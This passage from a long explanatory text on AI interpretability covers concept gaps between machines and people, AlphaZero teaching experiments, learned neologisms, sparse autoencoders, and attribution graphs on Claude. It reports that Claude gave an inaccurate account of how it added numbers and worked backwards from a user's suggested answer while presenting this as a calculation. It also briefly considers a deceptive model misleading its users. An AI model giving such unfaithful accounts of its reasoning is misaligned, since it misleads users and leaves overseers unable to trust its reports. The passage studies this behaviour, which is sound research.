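| Llama 3.3 wrote it freely | 58% | 58% |

The overall gain, which Hong and Roth present as an improvement, is small enough that chance could easily have produced it. If all the answers had been independent, the standard error of the gain would have been about 2.6 percentage points. Everyone did the task without the explanation first, so some of the increase in confidence may come from considering the same question a second time.

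When a follow-up question changed an assumption, the volunteers did worse than chance, probably because they expected the model to repeat its answer. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

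Much higher confidence with hardly any more accuracy resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, though Hong and Roth asked people how confident they were in each prediction, not how well they understood a mechanism. Their experiment measures whether people can predict outputs and the effects of changes. It can't show what a researcher could learn by running hundreds of follow-up queries on the model or examining its internal parts.

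Many researchers now use language models in place of human readers, which is cheaper. When Hong and Roth did this too, the explanations appeared far more useful than they had with people. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the models could apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. But even on questions that people had also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person much.

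Newer models do not necessarily give more useful explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines how two Qwen models explain their own mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended requests, which comes closer to the problem of foreseeing failure. Five other language models, from the small Gemma 3 to Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict what would change the behaviour. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help them. After extra training, the Qwen models gave confident and specific accounts of what would have changed their behaviour, but many were wrong. These accounts helped the weaker models but misled the stronger ones, which did better without them. No people took part in this test, so it is unclear whether they would respond more like the weaker models or the stronger ones.

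## When a model's concepts differ from human ones

The formulas and rules in these experiments described familiar things, such as bathrooms and absences from school. But training rewards a neural network for accurate outputs, whether or not it uses human concepts, so an accurate account of its algorithm may refer to properties that nobody has a word for. This difference between a model's concepts and people's, called a representation gap, could explain how someone might have a correct description of a network's algorithm and still be unable to predict what the network will do.

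### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the difference between machine and human concepts as two overlapping circles. M contains the concepts machines have and the abilities that depend on them, and H contains the concepts and abilities of people. The overlap is what both share, and M−H is what only machines have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) argues that most research on explaining AI covers only the overlap and tries to force the rest of M into it.

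Hewitt and colleagues illustrate M−H with a move from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a match. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, surprised both Lee and the commentators. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move came from a general pattern that people had not thought of, and write that nobody yet understands it.

Suppose a researcher traced move 37 to one pattern in AlphaGo's internal activity and called it g. "AlphaGo played there because g was high" might be correct. Anyone who could tell from a board whether g was high could use g to predict other moves. But Go players can't do this, so they learn from the sentence only that there was some reason for the move.

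For the coloured shapes, the missing concept is easy to supply. A "blick" is an object that is either a red cylinder or a blue box. The network's rule is "label blicks 1 and everything else 0", which is short and true but useless to someone who doesn't know what a blick is. Explaining the word takes one line because colour and shape are both in H. Nobody knows whether an explanation of g exists, or how long it would have to be.

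Move 37 may not have required a new concept. AlphaGo might have found it using ordinary concepts and more calculation than Lee could do. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They count the second and third as superhuman knowledge.

The circles also make the boundary look sharper than it probably is. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem to be shared differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity corresponded reasonably well to whether a text was positive or negative. Anyone who takes the label literally will mispredict the unit's activity wherever it departs from human judgement. A familiar word can therefore mislead readers more than an unfamiliar one like "blick", which they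 know they don't understand.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that the machine has and humans lack (M−H) in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows promising moves further ahead. AlphaZero also shares some concepts with humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from the trained network, although it was never trained on human games.

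For each position, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector v, which gives each activation a weight. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z.

To find such vectors without human labels, they used AlphaZero's own choices. The search yields a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rates lower. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases some concept, the weighted sum should be at least as high along that line as along a worse one, at every step t:

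v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ.

(For plans that work by avoiding something, the method reverses the inequality.) Many vectors satisfy these constraints, so the method picks the one with the smallest *L1 norm*, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This favours vectors with mostly zero weights, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

For example, suppose that a layer has only three numbers and each line has two steps:

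| Step | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (6, 1, 3) | (4, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality above, so suppose also that the weighted sums must differ by at least 1. The weights (0, 1, 2) achieve this at both steps and have an L1 norm of 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) also achieve it, and their norm of 0.5 is the smallest possible. The method would therefore choose (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the second and third numbers no weight.

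The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each. With so many numbers and so few steps, some vector will usually fit by accident. To reduce this risk, they also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off from it later, then filtered the results in several ways.

They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero rated different moves as best. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Concepts from these positions probably emerged late in training.

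Next, they tested whether another program could learn each concept. They collected *prototypes*, other positions that satisfy the same constraints. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on new ones as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

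The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and, for each set, calculated the main directions in which the activations vary. They kept a concept if directions from AlphaZero's games always reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number from human games. Suppose the vector is (0, 3, 4) and each set contributes one direction. If the human direction is (0, 1, 0), the best fit is (0, 3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 0, 1), the best fit is (0, 0, 4), with a squared error of 9, so the concept passes. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

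Neither filter directly measures what people know or can learn. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in human games, and the novelty filter would still count it as new. The student in the other filter was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it may have been able to learn things from the later version that a person could not.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues therefore tested the concepts on four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, all of them current or former world champions of some kind. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. The players first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or last phase.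 They didn't describe the concepts or tell the players which puzzles shared one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6% |

(The last row seems to contain a misprint, since a change of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

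All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 puzzles to 24. They became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in new positions, which is one of the three abilities that make up understanding. This did not require anyone to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. The study did not test whether the players could say how a change in the position would alter AlphaZero's plan, or where AlphaZero would go wrong.

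Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample is so small. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, about seven times the reported standard error of 0.12. But if each concept is one observation, the counts of better, unchanged and worse results imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still more than chance would usually produce. If the size of the changes is ignored, chance would make at least eight of the ten changes positive about 5% of the time.

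The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. Schut and colleagues accept that the examples might have primed them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, but think this less likely because players of this standard routinely search for such moves anyway. A control could have helped to settle this, such as also testing each player on a concept they had not studied. An equal improvement there would have pointed to general practice. The researchers had a control of this kind for the student program, but not for the human players.

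Even with the solutions in front of them, the grandmasters found some of the ideas difficult. In one puzzle, the player chose to move a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring the piece into the game. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, and retreats to e3 after Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. That pawn move exposes Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. This sacrifice gives White the better position only if the pawn is on h6, and otherwise it loses the game.

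Another puzzle for the same concept depends on pushing a pawn that protects White's king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

Every step in these plans is familiar, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a piece. But the plans break rules of thumb about keeping valuable pieces and protecting the king, so players may dismiss them too early. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people develop fixed expectations about which concepts are relevant in a position, and that AlphaZero is more flexible. If so, the grandmasters' expertise may have hindered them as well as helped them.

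Saying what the two puzzles have in common is much harder, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. When they related the concept to others that already had names, they found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, which are too general to help anyone choose a move.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think people need new words, or neologisms, for such concepts. Chess players have terms like "fork", for an attack on two pieces at once, and discussing a game without them would take much longer. A good word also has a useful level of detail. A network's complete calculation is too specific to apply to other cases, while a statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" is too vague to predict much. Hewitt and colleagues add that a new word discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as a human one.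 Calling the sentiment neuron sentiment_M, for example, would have reminded people that it might not track sentiment as they understand it.

Hewitt and colleagues recognise that naming a concept does not explain it. They say that a successful word must refer to something just beyond what people already understand. They borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn best from tasks they can manage only with guidance.

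The researchers tested the proposal on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word and trained only its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model. One was for keeping to a required length. Without it, Gemma never produced an answer of the requested length (400–600 or 600–1,000 words) on the test questions, but with it many answers were the right length. The other was for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The word made Gemma's guesses much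 more varied.

Only the third word, good_M, was meant to help people learn something about the model. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers and trained the word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for "extremely good_M" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely *not* good_M" answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one in the first case and refused in the second.

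This shows that the word works in a prompt, including with "not", which was absent from the word's training. It is weak evidence that new words help people understand a model, because the difference in ratings is small and nobody tested whether the word helped anyone predict how Gemma would rate an answer. A researcher could also have learned that Gemma rates refusals low by reading the answers it rated lowest, without inventing a word.

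### Asking a model what a word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) extended the method by asking the model to explain the words it had learned. They trained words for seven simple properties, such as flattery, brevity and giving wrong answers, on a small version of Gemma. Using these words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples.

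They then asked Gemma what each word meant and had another model turn its replies into a description. Because a description could be made up, they tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but the one for a word that made Gemma say "like" more often closed only 32%.

A description can pass this check without being accurate. The description for the wrong-answer word was to give random words or strings of characters, refuse to engage and make spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap, meaning the answers scored as more wrong than the training examples. But gibberish would score high for wrongness even if the new word didn't mean "gibberish" to the model.

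When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included the existing English word "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, the median fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. An English speaker who read that a model gives "lack answers" would misunderstand the description despite knowing the words.

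Most of the concepts in this study were human ones. The main exception was a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no ready sense of this property. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The study did not test whether people could also learn the concept.

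Work from 2026 also tests models rather than people. *Concept Tokens* (2026) reports that a learned word for the Eiffel Tower captured the concept well, but one for a fictional tower in Montevideo captured the general idea and did not reliably convey the facts. This suggests that a learned word mostly activates concepts a model already has, which would make it useful for naming those concepts but not for teaching the model something new. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for a particular trait, uses it as the entire system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) during further training, and removes it before people use the model.

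### Whether ordinary language is enough

One objection to neologisms is that existing words can already describe any concept, though sometimes only at length. Instead of "blick", for example, one can say "red cylinder or blue box". Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are impractical. They ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of using the word. Short words also combine easily, as in "houseboat".

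The disagreement is therefore more about convenience than about what language can express. The objection is trivially right, because an English text could spell out every multiplication in a network, but nobody would learn the network's concepts from it. A new word doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody still has to teach people what it means. The word helps only once people know the concept well enough to treat it as a single chunk, which may be why named concepts only slowed people down in the short experiment with aliens.

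The grandmasters' progress suggests that explicit descriptions of either sort may sometimes be unnecessary. They learned from examples, as people do when learning to recognise a face or a style of music. But someone who has learned a concept this way may only be able to pass it on by showing the examples again, and other people can't easily check whether they have learned the right concept.

### Whether models will come to share human concepts

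New words would matter less if models came to use human concepts anyway. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They compared models by which items each treats as similar. Suppose an image model picks out the ten photographs most like a photograph of a beach, and a language model picks out the ten captions most like that photograph's caption. If three of the ten captions belong to photographs the image model picked, the overlap is 30%. They reported that better language models tend to overlap more with image models.

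Models can agree in this way and still have different concepts. Two models might both group beaches with deserts, one because of the sand and the other because of the heat, and they would then group a frozen beach differently. Huh and colleagues themselves noted that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge. Models could also converge with each other but not with people. In one small example, two models shared a meaning for the word "lack" that English speakers don't use, although both models came from Google and may have had similar training.

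Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models become superhuman. They discuss the view that it will disappear as models grow, and grant that it may have seemed to narrow while models were catching up with people. But superhuman performance doesn't necessarily widen the gap, because a program can outperform people by calculating more with the same concepts. They also point out that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer for reasons nobody can explain. This is a real gap in present models, but weak evidence about later ones.

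Chess provides some direct evidence, though it is hard to interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al.) studies a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It uses probes, simple programs that try to detect a concept from a network's activations, to test for six human concepts such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%. Guessing between two equally common answers would give 50%.

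Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", but those layers might instead discard information about the centre once the network has used it, since they only have to produce a move. The high accuracy in early layers is also ambiguous, because those layers are close to the raw board and a probe might be able to compute the concept from that. To show that the network uses the concept, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether its moves change accordingly.

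They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. For knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), the accuracy of the best type of probe fell from 84% to 72%. They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns, and it does play much worse in this variant. But they had trained the probes on ordinary chess, so part of the fall may be due to the probes. Together with the findings on AlphaZero, these results suggest that chess programs share many concepts with people and may have others of their own. The results do not show whether the proportion of shared concepts grows or shrinks as programs improve.

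### Models that teach their users

If some of a model's concepts remain unfamiliar to people, a model that can hold a conversation might help explain them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people about itself, as a good tutor would. In *agentic interpretability*, the model keeps track of what the user knows and is confused about, and proactively chooses what to explain over many turns. The user, in turn, develops a better understanding of how the model works.

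One of their hypothetical examples extends the study of the grandmasters. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It could introduce a new concept under a name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. Players could also try their own moves and find out why AlphaZero rejects them, which Schut and colleagues suggest but did not include in their lessons. This could teach players how a change in the position affects the plan, as well as the plan itself.

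Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation with a model may leave out important behaviour and that a deceptive model could mislead its user. They consider direct inspection of a network's internal parts better suited to safety-critical uses. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see.

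The proposal comes with examples rather than an experiment. Kim and colleagues explain that an experiment would be difficult because every user takes the conversation in a different direction, so no two people receive the same explanation and it is hard to isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people to some extent. This is risky, since Hong and Roth found that explanations helped language models far more than they helped people.

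A persuasive tutor could also raise people's confidence without making their predictions much better, as GPT-4's explanations did in that experiment. A fair test would have people predict a model's behaviour in new cases after talking to the tutor, and compare them with people who spent the same time studying examples on their own. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat assistant that passes questions about a language model to specialised analysis tools and explains the results. The assistant lets people who can't program use these tools, but that isn't evidence that they understand the model any better.

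### Concepts people could never learn

M−H contains whatever people don't currently know, so it may include both concepts they could learn and concepts they never could. The difference matters for functional transparency, which requires that people be able to know the algorithm. Teaching may make a network transparent if the unfamiliar concepts it relies on are learnable, but a network that relies on unlearnable ones is what Humphreys calls essentially opaque.

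There is reasonably good evidence that models have concepts unfamiliar to humans. The machine meaning of "lack" was unknown until researchers found it by accident, and a reader can now learn it from one sentence. Grandmasters appear able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts, though there are doubts about the effect of practice and the sample size.

There is no comparable evidence for unlearnable concepts. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, but they had seen only four worked examples of each, in limited time and without explanation. The 97.6% of candidates that failed the teachability filter are not evidence either, because many may have been accidental patterns not worth learning. Because the filter selected the concepts that seemed easiest to teach, the study cannot be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

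Hewitt and colleagues assert that people won't be able to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make mistakes. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that sequences that appear meaningless to people can transmit concepts between models of the same family. Both cases show that models respond to patterns that people don't notice. But people might still be able to learn these patterns, and a statistical test or a better way of displaying the data may reveal them.

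A concept could also be too large for people to learn. For example, a network might depend on a million exceptions that follow no pattern. Someone who memorised one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need almost a year, and would forget many of them. Whether to call the concept unlearnable depends on how much time and help people are allowed, because a person with a computer could look up any exception immediately.

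Proving that nobody could ever learn a concept would require showing that no future training, notation or teaching method could make it learnable. Experiments can provide weaker evidence. If experts made no progress after months of practice with several teaching methods, while a student program learned the concept from the same examples, it would be reasonable to suspect that the experts could not learn it.

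## What has been recovered from large language models

A large language model uses the text so far to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Keller and Eisenmann note in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that people fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its architecture, training data and objective alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to recover the whole learned algorithm, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) that most work in the field addresses only fragments of this goal. For large models, this work has mostly produced explanations of single outputs.

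### Why neurons are poor units

Interpreting a language model one hidden unit, or neuron, at a time works badly because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

Suppose a network has only four neurons but represents six concepts, each by activating a different pair:

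| Concept | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Paris | 1 and 2 |
| Cricket | 1 and 3 |
| Anger | 1 and 4 |
| Rhyme | 2 and 3 |
| Law | 2 and 4 |
| Python code | 3 and 4 |

If a text involves only one of these concepts, the pair of active neurons identifies the concept. But a researcher who studies only neuron 1 will find that it responds to Paris, cricket and anger, and that switching it off disturbs all three. The scheme also fails when some concepts occur together. Cricket and law activate all four neurons, and so do Paris and Python code, so the two combinations can't be told apart. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most texts.

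### Extracting features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It converts the first network's activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (penalty for active features),

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for having fewer features active at a time.

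In the example, six features are enough. If n₁ and n₂ are the activations of the first two neurons, the feature for Paris is

ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1).

When only Paris is present, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0), the Paris feature is 1, and the other five features are 0. To rebuild the activations, the autoencoder adds the value of the Paris feature to neurons 1 and 2. A list with one feature per neuron would rebuild them equally well, but it would need two active features instead of one, so the penalty favours the list of concepts. But if Paris and cricket occur together, the activations are (2, 1, 1, 0), and the features for anger and rhyme wrongly come out as 1.

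The autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts, so researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Williams and colleagues warn that people use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property it stands for. A label is a claim about the property, so it can be wrong even if the autoencoder has correctly isolated the thing inside the network.

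An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them. A *transcoder* approximates what a layer of neurons computes, using sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a version whose features can also contribute to all later layers. Replacing the original model's neurons with these features produces what the paper calls a *replacement model*.

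The largest replacement model that researchers built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The researchers also tested a replacement for a smaller model with 18 layers. It chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. The features therefore capture much, but far from all, of what these models compute.

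### Linking features into an account of one output

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on one prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the original's attention (how much each token draws on earlier ones) and hold it fixed.

After these changes, the input to each feature is a sum. Every earlier feature contributes its activation times the weight of the connection. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, from a "capital city" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, and from an error node that contributes −0.5. The total is 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the researchers can say how much came from each source. A diagram of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt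 to the output, is called an *attribution graph*.

A full graph can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Even then, the graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group related features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

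Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features instead. Claude then answered "Sacramento", which an association between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph shows several calculations in parallel. One imprecisely adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gives a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, with a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The correct answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

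The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such an intermediate step. Suppose a single unit tried to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5, by adding a contribution p from the first digit to a contribution q from the second and responding if the total is positive. To respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0.

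These two totals add up to the same amount as p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of those must be positive too. The unit would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A first layer of units that each respond to a narrower combination, such as a 6 with a 9, avoids the problem.

Experiments on Claude mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the calculation of the last digit but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers. The graph showed which parts of the answer would change but did not reliably predict the new answer.

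The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year, 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone who knew only that Claude can do arithmetic would have had little reason to expect it to use the same feature in citations.

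Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for the longer conversation showed the same parallel calculations as before, with no sign of carrying. Their explanation is that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions, whereas training shaped its method of adding only through the answers.

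Someone who believed Claude's account would still predict its answers, because both methods give the correct sum. But the two methods would lead to different mistakes. If Claude carried digits, it might sometimes fail to carry and answer 85 for 36 + 59. It could not make that mistake on 31 + 52, which has nothing to carry. If it combines a last digit with an estimate, a poor estimate could make its answer to either problem ten too high or ten too low. The researchers did not test this prediction.

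In a more serious case, Claude's written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer. Claude had to multiply a cosine that was too hard for it to compute by 5, and check a user's suggestion that the answer was 4. The graph showed Claude working backwards from the 4 to a cosine of 0.8, which it then presented as the result of a calculation. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

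### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This fraction is their own judgement about prompts they chose, and it doesn't measure how much of Claude's algorithm is known. They say that the published cases are successes and capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

The failures have several causes:

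| What is missing | Example |
|---|---|
| How attention chooses where to look | Given three possible years for the end of the Second World War, Claude picks option B. The graph traces this to a feature that marks the correct option, but not to how the model identified 1945 as correct |
| Concepts without a feature | In a garbled request for a malicious program, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what triggered the refusal |
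| Features that are inactive | Features for familiar names can switch off a feature for being unable to answer. The graph normally shows only active features, so it misses this |
| Features at a useful level of detail | Claude completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single feature was active for all of them |

Holding attention fixed simplifies the sums but hides part of the algorithm. Larger sets of features leave less unexplained, but they tend to split a general concept into narrow ones, which can make the graph harder to read.

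The replacement model may also produce the original model's results in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. Their graphs therefore predict the effects of a change more accurately in nearby layers than in distant ones.

Reading a graph takes work too. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours. Each graph covers one token in one prompt. At an hour each, 10,000 graphs would take a person about five working years, and someone would still have to work out what the graphs have in common. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. They succeeded with addition but found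 most such connections hard to understand.

In their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They list incompleteness and scalability among the open problems, and false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation among the risks. A partial explanation is most dangerous when readers mistake it for a complete one, which is easy to do when it is a neat diagram of a few labelled boxes.

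### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, lists the words that a model's activations at a given point dispose it to say, immediately or later. It does not involve training a replacement model.

The lens starts from a derivative, which measures how much a small change in an activation would change the score of each possible output word. The derivative from a single prompt can be misleading. If the instructions are "say *dog* if the answer is Texas", strengthening the representation of Texas makes the word "dog" more likely. The lens therefore uses the average of the derivatives over many positions in 1,000 prompts, and on average a representation of Texas makes the word "Texas" more likely.

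Suppose a layer has two activations. On average, increasing the first by 1 adds 2 to the score of "Texas" and doesn't change the score of "dog", while increasing the second by 1 adds 3 to "dog" and doesn't change "Texas". If the activations are 4 and 1, the lens gives "Texas" a score of 8 and "dog" a score of 3, so "Texas" ranks first. Real layers have thousands of activations, and the lens scores every token in the vocabulary.

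The words on the list don't have to appear in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted. It also showed words for a bug when the model was reading code, and words for a protein's function when the model was given its sequence.

The *J-space* is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of the model's activity that a few of these words can describe at a time. They compare it to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small selection of information that the brain is thought to make available to many processes at once. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the capital, the currency or the continent. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.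 This is evidence that the model uses the representations the lens picks up.

The lens shows some of the quantities in the model's computation, but not the procedure that connects them. Similarly, a programmer watching a few variables as a program runs might see one change to "Texas" before the program prints "Austin", without knowing how the program got from one to the other.

The lens also cannot show most of the model's features, which lie outside the J-space, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, though the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. A concept with no human word would be missing from the list or would appear under a word that only partly fits. The lens is therefore least informative about the unfamiliar concepts for which some researchers want to invent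 new words.

### Training a model to be easier to read

All these methods try to make sense of a model after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

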